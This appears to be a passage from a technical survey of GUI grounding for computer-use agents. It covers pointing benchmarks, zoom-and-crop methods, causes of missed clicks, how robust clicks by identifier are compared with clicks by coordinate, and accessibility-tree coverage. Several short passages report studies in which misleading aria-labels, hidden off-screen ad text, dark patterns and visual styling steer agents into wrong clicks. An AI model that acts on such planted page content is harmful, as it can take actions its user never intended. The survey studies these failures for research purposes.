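A fair comparison would use the same screens and instructions for both, turn each chosen element into a click at the centre of its box, and score all clicks the same way. In a related test on 100 examples from ScreenSpot-Pro, Fu and colleagues had models choose the target from up to eight enlarged, numbered pictures of elements and, separately, point to it on the full screenshot. The general-purpose model GLM-5.3-Flash chose the right picture 85% of the time but hit the target only 19% of the time. Choosing was the easier task, since the researchers had already narrowed the search to the right part of the screen, but a model can evidently still recognise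 a control far more often than it can click it.

### Four tests of pointing

ScreenSpot has 1,272 instructions for more than 600 screenshots of phones, computers and websites, according to *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025). Each example consists of a screenshot, an instruction and the target's bounding box. ScreenSpot-v2 has the same number of instructions, but its makers corrected wrong and ambiguous labels by hand, so scores on the two versions are not interchangeable.

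Many of the targets in these tests are large. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScreenSpot-Pro* that ScreenSpot includes pieces cropped from full screens, and that its targets cover 2.01% of the image on average. They built a harder test from 1,581 full-screen screenshots, each paired with one instruction. Its targets cover 0.07% of the image on average, which on a 4K screen would be a square about 76 pixels wide, with ten times the area of the Save icon.

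The screenshots come from 23 applications, including Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB, and three operating systems. Some span two monitors. People with at least five years' experience of a program captured its screens during their normal work, and immediately drew the boxes and wrote the instructions. They turned off display scaling, which would have enlarged the controls. At least two people checked each example.

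When the test came out in 2025, the best model, OS-Atlas-7B, hit 18.9% of the targets. It hit 28.1% of the text targets but only 4.0% of the icons.

In *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025) object that some of ScreenSpot-Pro's difficulty comes from resolutions that people rarely use. Their test, OSWorld-G, has 564 examples on ordinary 720p and 1080p screens, taken from agents' attempts at *OSWORLD* tasks. Its difficulty comes from the instructions. One example requires the model to place the cursor between a word and a number, and another requires it to close the top notification bar of several. In 54 examples, the target is not on the screen, and the correct response is to decline.

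The annotators tested their labels in the real software, especially in borderline cases, and spent about half an hour on each example, or some 280 hours in total. The model Seed1.5-VL scored highest in the original comparison, at 62.9%. It hit 73.9% of the targets that involved matching text, but 47.0% of those that needed fine control, such as sliders and positions within text.

### Scores in late 2026

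The table gives some of the high scores researchers reported in the second half of 2026. For the middle column, the model gave one answer from the full screenshot. For the last column, it could enlarge parts of the screen before answering.

| Test | One direct answer | With zooming |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 95.3% (UI-Venus-72B) | 96.8% (GPT-5.5 with GUI-Lens) |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 74.8% (GPT-5.5) | 87.9% (GPT-5.5 with GUI-Lens) |
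| OSWorld-G, without the 54 missing targets | 81.8% (MiniMax-M3.1) | 85.3% (GLM-5.3-Flash with GUI-Lens) |

The newer model GPT-6.1-Sol probably scores higher on ScreenSpot-Pro than any model in the table. Fu and colleagues found that it hit 96 of 100 sampled targets with a single direct answer for each. The sample is small, so the model's accuracy on the whole test could plausibly be from 90% to 98%.

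ScreenSpot-v2 no longer separates the strongest models. UI-Venus-72B, a large model trained for interfaces, scored 95.3% and the much smaller GroundGUI scored 95.2%, a difference of about one example. With 1,272 examples, chance could easily move either score by a percentage point. Some of the remaining errors may also come from incorrect labels, which a model could match only by accident.

OSWorld-G scores depend a good deal on whether they include examples where the target is missing. Xie and colleagues report 65.4% for GroundGUI on the full test, which includes these examples, while the scores in the table leave them out. A model that hit every real target but never declined to click would score 90.4% on the full test and 100% on the shorter one.

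### Cropping, enlarging and mapping back

Zooming, or coarse-to-fine search, splits pointing into stages. The model first chooses a region of the screen that should contain the target. The harness cuts that region out of the original screenshot, enlarges it and sends it back to the model, which either chooses a smaller region or gives a point. The harness then converts the point into a position on the full screen.

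Suppose that the region runs from x₀ to x₁ and from y₀ to y₁ on the screen, and that the model sees it as an image of width W and height H. If the model answers (u, v), then u/W is the fraction of the way across the image at which the point lies. Multiplying this fraction by the region's real width, x₁ − x₀, gives the distance from the region's left edge in screen pixels. Adding x₀ gives the distance from the left edge of the screen. The same reasoning applies vertically, so

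x = x₀ + (u / W) · (x₁ − x₀) and y = y₀ + (v / H) · (y₁ − y₀)

For the Save icon at (3024, 76), the model might choose the region from x = 2720 to 3360 and from y = 0 to 360. The harness enlarges it to 1280 by 720, which makes the icon 48 pixels wide and puts its centre at (608, 152). If the model answers (600, 158), the click goes to

x = 2720 + (600 / 1280) · 640 = 3020 and y = 0 + (158 / 720) · 360 = 79

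This is on the icon. The model was 8 pixels too far left in the enlarged image, but that is only 4 pixels on the screen. If the harness had shrunk the whole screenshot to 1280 by 720 instead, the same 8-pixel error would have become 24 pixels, and the click would have missed. (A harness that forgot to add x₀ would click at x = 300, on the other side of the screen.)

A single crop can substantially improve accuracy. In ReGround, the model guesses where the target is, the harness crops the screenshot around that guess, and the model predicts again from the crop. With crops of 1024 by 1024 pixels, this extra prediction raised OS-Atlas-7B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 18.9% to 40.2%. With crops of 512 by 512 pixels, the score rose to only 25.1%. A smaller crop shows the target in more detail, but it removes surroundings that help identify the target and is more likely to leave the target out.

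### When the first crop leaves out the target

If the crop leaves out the target, the model can't select a point on it. Suppose a document contains a picture of a floppy disk at (1500, 1200), and the model mistakes it for the Save icon. A crop half the screen's width and height, centred on that guess, runs from x = 540 to 2460. The real icon is outside the crop, at x = 3024, so examining the crop more closely can make the click more precise but can't correct the mistake.

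Hit accuracy is c × s, where c is the share of final crops that contain the target and s is the share of those crops in which the model hits it. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed c, just as an agent that can only choose marked elements cannot do better than the detector that marks them. Each extra round of cropping is another chance to lose the target. If each round keeps it 90% of the time, it remains after three rounds only 73% of the time.

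This may be why the simplest method, ReGround, scored highest (40.2%) among those that Li and colleagues tested without a separate planning model. Cropping three times around successive guesses scored 31.9%. But ReGround can also fail when its first guess is far off. When told to delete a file or folder, it first guessed a point far from the button and ended up clicking a file tab in a code editor behind the correct window.

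Li and colleagues improved on it with ScreenSeekeR, in which GPT-4o proposes likely areas for the target and the search can move to another area if the first fails. OS-Atlas-7B reached 48.1% with ScreenSeekeR, although GPT-4o alone hit only 0.8% of the targets.

### GMS: one model searches, another points

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Scanner Meets Specialist Locator*, describe a system called GMS that also combines two models. A general model, the Scanner, decides where to look, and a small grounding model, the Locator, gives positions. A search goes through five stages:

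1. The harness divides the screenshot into a 3-by-3 grid, and the Scanner scores each cell from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to contain the target.
2. It divides the best cells in the same way, and stops when a region is less than 600 pixels wide or high.
3. The Locator gives a point in each remaining region, and the Scanner checks a 125-by-125-pixel crop around that point.
4. The Scanner compares the crops that passed and chooses one.
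5. The harness enlarges the chosen crop five times. Both models propose a final position, and the Scanner decides between them.

GMS keeps several regions, so one bad choice doesn't have to end the search. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 2.0% alone and OS-Atlas-4B scored 3.7%, but together they scored 35.7%. Removing the check in the third stage lowered the score to 27.8%, the largest drop from removing any one of the three stages tested.

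The tenfold improvement partly reflects how the researchers tested Gemini alone. They asked it for pixel coordinates, but Gemini 2.5 Pro normally uses a scale from 0 to 1000. If the earlier model also used that scale, many of its answers could have been in the wrong units. Fu and colleagues found that changing the coordinate format can shift a model's accuracy by 30 to 50 percentage points. In GMS, Gemini mostly chooses from numbered cells, so the units matter much less. The gain with a better Locator is a more useful guide, and UGround-V1-7B's accuracy rose from 31.4% to 54.5% with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the Scanner.

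The paper gives no timings, but GMS needs many model calls. On a 4K screen, two rounds of division produce regions of 427 by 240 pixels. If GMS kept three cells each time, it would have nine regions to check, which would take 18 calls before the last two stages began.

### BAMI: several guesses and a judge

*BAMI*, presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026, lets a grounding model make more than one prediction. After the model predicts a box, the harness covers that part of the screenshot and runs the model again, which forces it to predict a different location. A second model, such as GPT-5, then picks the best of two or three candidates. The harness crops the screenshot to 50–70% of its size around the chosen box and repeats the process once.

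*BAMI*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, reports that combining cropping with choosing among candidates raised TianXi-Action-7B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 51.9% to 57.8%. Cropping alone gave 55.2%, and choosing among candidates alone gave 54.3%. With a small, locally run judge in place of GPT-5, accuracy still reached 56.2%. Crops below 40% of the original size helped less, and accuracy fell after the second round.

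With two rounds and two or three candidates in each, BAMI needs four to six predictions and two calls to the judge, compared with one prediction for an ordinary click. This extra computation can add little accuracy over a method that uses fewer predictions. BAMI raised OS-Atlas-7B to 41.6%, while ReGround raised it to 40.2% with two predictions. The papers may have used slightly different settings, but both started from the same 18.9%.

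### GUI-Lens: crops that the model can take back

In GUI-Lens, the model chooses the position and size of each crop, and crops don't have to be centred on an earlier click. The harness then draws the proposed crop or click on the image, and the same model checks it against the instruction. If the model rejects the proposal, the search starts again from the full screen. With GPT-5.5, the system allows up to eight crops and six retries.

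The gains are largest for models that locate targets poorly. Gemma-4-31B, which receives each screenshot at only about 0.65 megapixels, rose from 7.5% to 69.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 57.4% to 82.3%. In a test on 300 examples with GPT-5.5, removing the crops lowered accuracy by 10.4 points, while removing the check lowered it by only 1.7, a drop that could be due to chance. Two weaker models lost 5 to 6 points without the check.

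A lighter version with at most two crops and no checking was 10.3 points more accurate than a single answer from GPT-5.5 and took 1.27 times as long. The extra time seems reasonable for clicking a tiny icon, but an agent would waste it on a large, obvious button.

Zooming can also make a good model less accurate. With GUI-Lens, GPT-6.1-Sol went from 96 hits to 95, and the related GPT-6-Luna from 82 to 80. Both models receive every screenshot at full resolution, so a crop adds less new detail. In the three cases that GPT-6.1-Sol got right on its own but missed with GUI-Lens, the final step selected a similar-looking element, such as an original file instead of its copy. The crop showed the files clearly, but that step did not have the reasoning from earlier rounds. Some simpler zooming methods reduce accuracy more on ordinary screens. On OSWorld-G, all three models that Fu and colleagues tested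 scored lower with ZoomClick, which enlarges the area around a predicted click, than when they answered directly.

### Why a click misses

A miss can have at least four causes, and they call for different remedies.

**The model chose the wrong target.** It may have misinterpreted an icon or confused the target with a similar element. Zooming helps if the details were too small to see, but not if the model can't interpret the icon.

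When the model finds the right target but gives an imprecise point, the click lands just outside the target's bounding box or on a neighbouring control. A larger image usually helps.

**The instruction was ambiguous.** When every message has a Delete button, "Click Delete" could refer to any of them. The planner has to specify which one to click.

A correct click can count as a miss when the annotator drew the target box in the wrong place or around the wrong element. Only correcting the test's labels fixes this error.

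Zhang and colleagues examined 50 of TianXi-Action-7B's misses on ScreenSpot-Pro. They hid random parts of each screenshot, asked the model for a new prediction 300 times, and mapped where its answers fell. In 27 cases (54%), similar regions or misleading wording had distracted the model. The researchers call this "ambiguity bias", although the model made the wrong choice and the instruction was not necessarily ambiguous. In 7 cases (14%), the model did not recognise the target. In 10 cases (20%), it found the target but its predictions were consistently off. The other 6 cases (12%) fitted no category.

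The model missed 48.1% of its targets. If a fifth of those misses were due to poor aim, perfect aim would have raised its accuracy by almost 10 points, to about 62%. Eliminating distraction would have added about 26 points. These figures are rough because, with 50 cases, the true share of misses due to poor aim could be anywhere from about a tenth to a third.

TianXi-Action-7B was trained to point, so it makes sense that most of its trouble had other causes. For general models, pointing can be the main difficulty. The table shows more results from the 100 examples that Fu and colleagues used. A click is "near" if the whole target lies inside a window centred on the click, with half the screen's width and height. "Recognises" refers to choosing among the numbered pictures.

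| Model | Hits | Near | Recognises | Hits with GUI-Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1% | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6% | 80% | 64% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 22% | 78% | 78% | 80% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 46% | 92% | 94% | 83% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 82% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96% | 98% | 99% | 95% |

Gemma often fails to recognise the target, so better aim would not help it much. DeepSeek usually recognises the target and clicks in the right part of the screen but narrowly misses, so cropping suits it well. With GUI-Lens, it hit slightly more targets than it had initially been near, so some searches must have moved outside the first window. Llama was near the target about as often as DeepSeek but gained only half as much. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning, because DeepSeek reasons at length about each crop and can discard bad ones, while Llama ran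 without reasoning.

Accuracy also depends on target size. Across eight models, direct clicks hit only 7% of targets narrower than half an image patch, compared with about 60% of those at least one patch wide. GPT-6.1-Sol missed a 23-pixel icon called "Chip planner" in all three attempts on the original screenshot, but hit it in all three when the researchers enlarged the screenshot by 50%, so it must have interpreted the instruction correctly.

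Rewording an instruction can test whether its wording causes a model's errors. For every example in OSWorld-G, Xie and colleagues wrote a second instruction that requires no knowledge of software. For instance, they replaced "Open the filter function for search settings" with a description of a funnel icon to the right of the search settings bar. Models generally did better with the new wording. However, the original was clear to anyone who knows that a funnel means "filter", so part of the gain came from supplying that knowledge rather than from removing ambiguity.

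### From one click to a whole task

The earlier estimate for a task of 67 clicks rests on a simple formula. If each click succeeds with probability p, the errors are independent, and the agent can't recover from any of them, the chance of getting n clicks right is pⁿ. For 30 clicks,

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21 and 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

Reducing the error rate from 5% to 1% raises the chance of a perfect run from about 21% to 74%. For a 90% chance, the agent could miss only about one target in 285. Most grounding tests are too small to measure differences at that level.

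Real agents do better because they can recover from many misses, such as a click on an empty part of a toolbar. Suppose that an agent notices 80% of its misses and gets one more attempt at each, also with 95% accuracy. Its success rate per click becomes

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988

and its chance of getting through 30 clicks rises from 21% to about 70%. But it can't take back every mistake. A click on Send instead of Save may be final.

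The second attempt is also less independent of the first than this assumes. If an agent sends the same screenshot to the same model, it may well miss again in the same way, as GPT-6.1-Sol did with the "Chip planner" icon. It has a better chance if it changes something, for example by enlarging the area, rewording the description or using a keyboard shortcut.

Errors can also cluster on particular targets. Suppose a task needs 30 clicks on only five different buttons, and each button has a 95% chance of being one the agent always hits and a 5% chance of being one it never hits. The chance of finishing is then 0.95⁵, or about 77%, even though the average accuracy is still 95%. But when this agent fails, retrying the same click does not help, because the task needs a button that the agent never hits.

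## What breaks each kind of reference

A reference is robust if it still reaches the intended target when the same interface changes in a way that should not matter. For example, if a Save button moves 200 pixels to the left, the agent should still press it. Robustness is different from transfer to new software, where the agent has to recognise controls it has never encountered.

Such a change can make a reference out of date if it happens after the agent has chosen its target but before the click. If it happens earlier, the agent observes the changed screen and makes a new reference, but the new screen may be harder for the model to read.

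### The seconds before a click

By the time an agent clicks, its screenshot or list of elements is usually several seconds old. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average delay of 6.51 seconds, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23, on ten *OSWORLD* tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. If something on the screen changed at random about once a minute, roughly one click in ten would follow a change that was missing from the model's input. Many of these changes would be harmless, but some would move or cover the target.

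*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and partly covers the area an agent may be about to click. The click can then open the advertisement instead of the article. A person would normally see the advertisement appear and either wait or close it.

The study tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built web cases and five real websites. In some cases, the layout changed while the agent was deciding what to do, such as when a subscription notice covered a link or a rotating display moved to the next item. Agents that clicked by coordinate failed across these cases. Agents that acted on elements often reached the right target, and if the element had disappeared, the action typically failed instead of landing on something else.

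An agent's fragility depended more on how it acted than on what it observed. The agent Midscene reads the page's structure but clicks at coordinates, and it was as fragile as agents that use only screenshots.

Other cases changed information instead of layout. In one, the user wanted a ticket for no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had checked it. The Buy button didn't move, so an identifier and a point would both still reach it, and the agent would buy a ticket over the user's limit. A robust reference doesn't help when the change should have altered the decision. Every agent failed on at least one type of change.

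### Seven changes, one target

The table shows what usually happens when the interface changes between the observation and the click. The entries apply to a harness that keeps a link from each identifier to the live element and does not check the screen again before clicking.

| Change | Identifier | Point |
|---|---|---|
| The window moves | Reaches the target | Clicks the old position |
| The display changes scale | Reaches the target | Usually misses |
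| A dialog opens over the target | A direct press may still reach the target, but a mouse click hits the dialog | Hits the dialog |
| A list changes order | Usually follows the item | Clicks whatever is now in that row |
| The page replaces the element with an identical one | Usually fails | Reaches the new element |
| The target's label changes | Reaches the target | Reaches the target |
| The colour theme changes | Reaches the target | Reaches the target |

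If a numbered mark stands for a box from a detector, the harness clicks the centre of that box, so the mark goes out of date just as a point does. If it stands for an element of the page, the harness can find the element again. WebVoyager, a web agent that numbers page elements on the screenshot, resisted the layout changes in the tests by Jiang and colleagues.

An identifier can also lose this advantage, because some harnesses save each element's position along with its number and click that position later. The click is then no more robust than a click at a point, even though the model chose an element.

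**A moved window.** Suppose the Save icon from the earlier example sits in a toolbar with an icon every 32 pixels. If the window moves 200 pixels to the left after the screenshot, a click at the old position lands on the sixth icon to the right of Save. The harness receives no error, because the computer carried out the click at the requested position.

**A reordered list.** If a new email arrives at the top of an inbox, every other message moves down one row. An agent that clicks where the third message's Delete button was deletes the message that used to be second. An identifier normally avoids this mistake because the button it refers to moves with its message. But some programs keep the same row elements and only change the text inside them. There, an agent that uses the identifier for the third row's button also deletes the wrong message.

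Web pages often rebuild a section after an update, replacing a button with a new one that looks the same. A click at the old point still works, but the identifier fails because the harness has linked it to an element that no longer exists. The harness can search for a similar element, but it might choose the wrong one of several Delete buttons.

A model that keeps earlier element lists in its memory may answer with a number from one of them. The harness then clicks whichever element has that number in the current list.

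New labels and colour themes matter more at the next observation, or when an agent saves a reference for later use. AppAgent builds some of its identifiers partly from an element's content, so a new label could make a saved identifier useless. Switching from a light to a dark theme doesn't change the names in an accessibility tree, but a detector may miss some elements in the new colours, and a model that gives coordinates has to recognise the same icons even though they look different.

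### The same page at another size

*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models make new references on a changed page. The researchers drew 390 steps from saved *Mind2Web* pages and produced four versions of each screenshot: the original, the page at 70% zoom, the page with smaller text, and the page with a new visual style and the buttons in a different order. They reviewed the examples by hand and kept only those where the target was still clear in all four versions.

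Each target also had two instructions. One named it directly, as in "Click on 'Submit' button", and the other described its position relative to a neighbour, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'". The table shows hit accuracy for the three models, which all have 7 billion parameters and the same base model.

| Model | Named, original | Named, 70% zoom | Neighbour, original | Neighbour, 70% zoom |
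|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1 | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |

Zooming out lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 9 of 12 comparisons. Wang and colleagues think the models rely partly on remembered positions, because some clicks landed where the target had been at the original size. But 70% zoom also cuts each target's area roughly in half, and smaller targets are harder to hit. Both effects probably contributed to the drop.

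The new styles and smaller text had little effect on overall accuracy. Only one of the 24 comparisons was significant, about what chance would produce. Individual predictions were much less stable. The new style changed 14.9% of them from a hit to a miss or the reverse, almost as many as the 15.5% that changed with zoom. But the new style made 378 predictions worse and 320 better, so most of the changes cancelled out, while zoom made 485 worse and 241 better.

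An average can therefore hide changes that matter to a user. If an agent submits the same form every week, a redesign could break a click that used to work, and the agent's new success on another website would not help that user.

The kind of instruction mattered more than any change to the page. Describing a target by its neighbour instead of its name lowered scores by 27 to 56 points. Planners sometimes need such descriptions, for example to pick out one of several identical Delete buttons.

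Training on altered pages did not work here. The researchers trained UI-TARS-1.5 on 6,500 altered examples and then on about 25,000, and the larger set made the model worse. This is a weak test because the method adjusted only 0.042% of the model's parameters. All three models are small and old by late 2026 standards, and a model such as GPT-6.1-Sol might lose much less accuracy.

Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, found that models including UGround were highly sensitive to low resolution and to deliberate alterations of the image.

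### A magnifier and a keyboard

In *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) had eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people carry out 60 everyday Windows tasks, such as making a chart in Excel or adding a song to a playlist. The researchers then ran two models on the tasks under normal conditions, with only a keyboard, and with the screen magnified to 150%.

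| Model | Normal | Keyboard only | 150% magnification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.3% | 41.7% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |

The magnifier reduced the number of tasks Claude completed from 47 to 17. At 150% magnification, only about 44% of the normal view fits on the display, so the agent has to move the view to find a control and remember what is outside it. Clicks will also land in the wrong place if the harness does not account for the magnifier when it converts coordinates. Small targets are unlikely to explain the drop, since magnification makes every control larger.

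An accessibility tree can list controls outside the magnified view, so an agent that chooses by identifier might lose less, but the experiment gives no direct evidence for this.

The keyboard condition is less informative about references, because the agent could not point at anything. It had to move from one control to the next and keep track of which was active. Claude evidently depended on the mouse for many tasks. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found that the sighted participants also mainly used the mouse, while the blind and low-vision participants mainly used the keyboard.

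### The argument for identifiers

People who prefer identifiers often argue that they survive layout changes and are therefore more robust. The argument has three premises:

1. An identifier refers to an element, while a point refers to a place.
2. Layout changes usually move elements without replacing them.
3. The tree matches what is on the screen.

The web tests by Jiang and colleagues support the first two premises, with exceptions for saved positions and replaced elements. The weak premise is that the tree matches the screen. An identifier can point to exactly the element the model chose, but the action can still be wrong because the model relied on a false description of the screen.

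Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We There Yet?* that a web page's tree may be incomplete or out of date, because scripts can add content after the harness has read it.

Other trees are current but misleading. Web developers can give a button an "aria-label", a text description for screen readers and similar tools. Mergify's *aria labels are dead weight* explains that this label replaces the button's visible text in the tree instead of adding to it. If a button's text and label are both "Save" and a developer later changes only the text to "Publish", the button is still labeled "Save" in the tree. An agent that reads only the tree might publish a draft that its user wanted to save.

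*How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) describes a test of an extreme version of this problem. The web consultancy MERJ put misleading labels on two buttons and told agents to save a document. One agent pressed Cancel first in all 25 of its runs. Stable identifiers would not have prevented this.

The test shows how badly a wrong label can mislead an agent, but not how often real websites have such labels. Zecchini also warns that the results apply to particular versions of the agents, which changed a good deal during the research that began in November 2025. A website's owner might never learn that an agent clicked the wrong element, because the visit can look like any other.

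Trees can also contain text that people can't see but that can influence an agent. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested three language models that worked mainly from the DOM, along with OpenAI's Operator, which works from pixels, on a copy of a news website with various advertisements. The agents ignored purely visual invitations to click, and they clicked banners only when these had button elements laid over them or text labels placed off the screen.

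The order of elements in a tree may also mislead an agent. According to *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), agents that use the DOM tend to process elements in the order of the page's code rather than by visual prominence. A warning that dominates the screen could be near the end of a long list of elements.

### The argument for pixels

The argument that pixels cannot mislead the agent, because they show what the user sees, is partly right. A screenshot leaves out off-screen labels, and mistakes on the screen, such as a wrong word on a button, are more likely to get noticed because they are in front of everyone who uses the page. According to the Mergify article, almost nobody on teams that build web interfaces has ever turned on a screen reader, so a wrong label in the tree could remain there for years.

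However, a screenshot doesn't always show what a click will do. A page may place a transparent layer over a form while it saves the user's data. The buttons look normal in the screenshot, but the layer receives the click. A disabled button may also look active because the designer did not make it grey. The tree would usually list it as disabled, while an agent with only a screenshot might click it several times with no effect.

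The screenshot may also be out of date by the time the agent clicks. A person looking at the screen at that moment would see the Forbes advertisement, but the agent's screenshot still shows the article.

Finally, what appears on screen can mislead agents as well as people. An agent that recognises buttons by their appearance could click an advertisement that imitates a Download button.

Visual design can influence an agent even when it doesn't imitate anything. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the appearance of one item on each of five web pages, including lists of laptops and hotels, but left its content alone. They gave four agents 50 attempts at each version. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent chose the item 36.4% of the time on the original pages, 49.6% when it had an orange background, and 5.5% when it was in a sidebar.

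The agent was free to choose any item and the experiment measured its preferences, so these clicks were not grounding errors. Font and text colour had no consistent effect, and highlighting one item is different from changing the colours of a whole page. Still, the results suggest that a screenshot does not give an agent neutral information.

### Three weeks with eight blind users

Kodandaram and colleagues studied agents in ordinary use, whereas most of these experiments deliberately change one thing. For three weeks, eight blind people who rely on screen readers used a program called OLLA to give an agent commands on their own Windows computers. They issued 1,258 commands in 12 applications, mostly Microsoft Office programs, and GPT-5 completed 52.5% of them.

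The researchers later gave the same commands to four other models, starting each one in a fresh copy of the application. Claude Sonnet completed 48.5% of them, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use 43.9%, UI-TARS 39.8% and Qwen3-VL 37.9%. Some participants avoided sensitive tasks or stopped trying tasks like those that had failed before, so the rates could have been different if they had tried everything they wanted to do.

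Grounding errors were common even though every model received both the accessibility tree and a screenshot. They occurred in 147 (24.6%) of the 597 commands that GPT-5 did not complete. The model invented names or types of controls, or gave coordinates that did not match the intended element. For the command "Protect this document with a password" in Word, a model looked under the Home tab for a control that was under Review.

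In another 128 cases, GPT-5 failed to find a control that it could reach only through a menu or dialog. Agents could set Word's margins to "Narrow", which appears as soon as the Margins menu opens, but they failed on custom margins, which require a further dialog. A better element list or a sharper image of the current view would not have been enough, because the right element was not yet on the screen.

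GPT-5 also followed familiar procedures that did not fit the current interface, which happened in 102 of the unsuccessful cases. Commands that worked in Word sometimes failed in OneNote because the model followed the steps for Word. Redesigning a program could cause the same kind of mistake, since a model may look for a button where it used to be.

Annotators could give a failure more than one cause, so these numbers may overlap. If GPT-5 had completed all 147 commands affected by grounding errors, its success rate would have risen to about 64%. Eliminating the grounding errors alone would probably have raised it less, because some of those commands would have failed for another reason.

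## Carrying over to unfamiliar software

A GUI agent generalises if it works on applications, platforms, languages and displays that were absent from its training. Suppose a user asks an agent trained mostly on web pages to measure a wall in a program for architects. The agent may fail for lack of coverage, because the program's tree has no entry for the measuring tool that the agent could refer to. Or it may fail for lack of transfer, because the tool is visible but the agent has never seen its icon and doesn't recognise it. Coverage depends mostly on how developers built the software, and transfer depends mostly on what the model has learned.

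### Why coordinates seem to work everywhere

Gou and colleagues made the main argument for coordinates when they introduced UGround. People operate all kinds of software by looking at a screen and using a mouse, keyboard or touchscreen, so an agent with the same abilities should need nothing more. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every graphical interface has pixels.
2. Not every interface has a usable tree.
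3. One set of mouse-and-keyboard actions fits all of them.
4. A model that can point at targets in a screenshot can therefore work with any interface.

The first premise is true, although an agent also needs permission to see the pixels, and some banking apps block screenshots. The third premise is nearly true of desktop computers, but phones need extra actions such as swipes and long presses. Shen and colleagues note that a calendar change that is simple in a desktop dialog may involve picker wheels and an on-screen keyboard on a phone.

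An agent can output a point on any screen, but whether the point lands on the right control depends on how well the agent's ability to locate controls transfers to unfamiliar software. The premises don't cover transfer, so the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

### How many controls have a name

Good evidence supports the second premise. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examines 17,373,614 elements from Rico (2017) and AndroidControl (2024), two collections of Android screens that researchers use to train and test agents.

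About two million of these elements needed a content description, a short text that developers write for elements with no text of their own. The study counted an element as needing one if it was visible, showed no text, and was either an image or something the user could operate. The table shows how many had one.

| Elements that need a description | Rico (2017) | AndroidControl (2024) |
|---|---|---|
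| All | 17.74% | 57.27% |
| Tappable graphics | 33.20% | 62.75% |
| Buttons | 45.28% | 72.26% |
| Images | 9.62% | 58.42% |
| Text fields, checkboxes, switches and pickers | 2.20% | 27.21% |

Rico and AndroidControl also differ in their choice of apps, method of capture and version of Android, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich warn against concluding that Android developers became three times as careful in seven years. Rico drew broadly on more than 9,300 free apps. AndroidControl covers 833 apps that its makers chose for demonstrating tasks, and these were probably better maintained to begin with.

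The percentages are also lower bounds. The count includes some decorative images that need no description, because a tree doesn't distinguish them from meaningful ones. A text field may get its name from a hint such as "Enter your email", but counting hints raised the last figure for AndroidControl only to 30.99%.

An agent can still press an element that has no description, but it has to guess what the element does. The text beside a checkbox may be enough to guess from, but for a row of five unnamed icons, the agent would do better to look at the screenshot.

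### Controls that are not in the tree

The Android study counts only elements that appear in a tree, which leaves out some controls. The tree may contain only one node for an entire drawing canvas, as in the earlier example of a diagram with 30 shapes.

Remote desktops have the same problem on a larger scale. The program runs on a server, and the user's computer receives little more than video of it. The program may have an excellent accessibility tree on the server, but the local tree may contain only a window. An agent could use the server's tree if someone installed the necessary software there, but many organisations would not allow that.

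In the 12 cross-platform tasks of Shen and colleagues' *OS-Omni*, a program called scrcpy shows an Android phone in a window on a Windows or Ubuntu desktop, and the agent operates both devices with the desktop's mouse and keyboard. Working from screenshots, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 10 of the tasks, the same share as people did.

Programs can also draw their own controls instead of using the operating system's standard ones. The developer then has to describe each control to the accessibility interface separately, and may not do so. *ScaleCUA* (2025), a project that collected training data on several platforms, reports that even parts of Apple's System Settings on macOS have no corresponding accessibility tree. The project recovered the missing controls by running OmniParser on screenshots.

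Pixels therefore give better coverage, and an agent without them can do very little in these cases, but better coverage does not make an unfamiliar program easy to use. In AndroidControl's test data, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found descriptions on 54.78% of the elements that needed them in apps absent from the training data, and on 55.17% in the test set drawn from familiar apps. These rates are nearly the same, so missing descriptions would not explain any drop in agents' performance on the unfamiliar apps.

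### From web pages to desktop programs

UGround is an unusually clear test of transfer because its training data included web pages and Android screens but no desktop screenshots. Gou and colleagues still expected it to work on desktops because interfaces look similar across platforms.

They were largely right. On ScreenSpot, UGround hit 82.5% of desktop text targets and 63.6% of desktop icons and other controls without text. On web pages, its main source of training data, it hit 80.4% of text targets and 70.4% of the others. A version trained only on the main web dataset, with no phone or desktop screens, did about equally well on all three platforms. With GPT-4o describing the targets, this version hit 88.1% of text targets on desktops, 89.0% on phones and 84.8% on the web.

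Text probably carries over well because the word "Print" looks much the same everywhere. Icons vary more. Gou and colleagues examined UGround's failures and found that it could interpret popular icons and those with an obvious meaning, such as a clock for an alarm. It had trouble with icons whose meaning is specific to one program, such as the two cartoon people that stand for the contact list in Microsoft Outlook. Practice with web pages would not teach a model what that picture means, but the program's documentation might.

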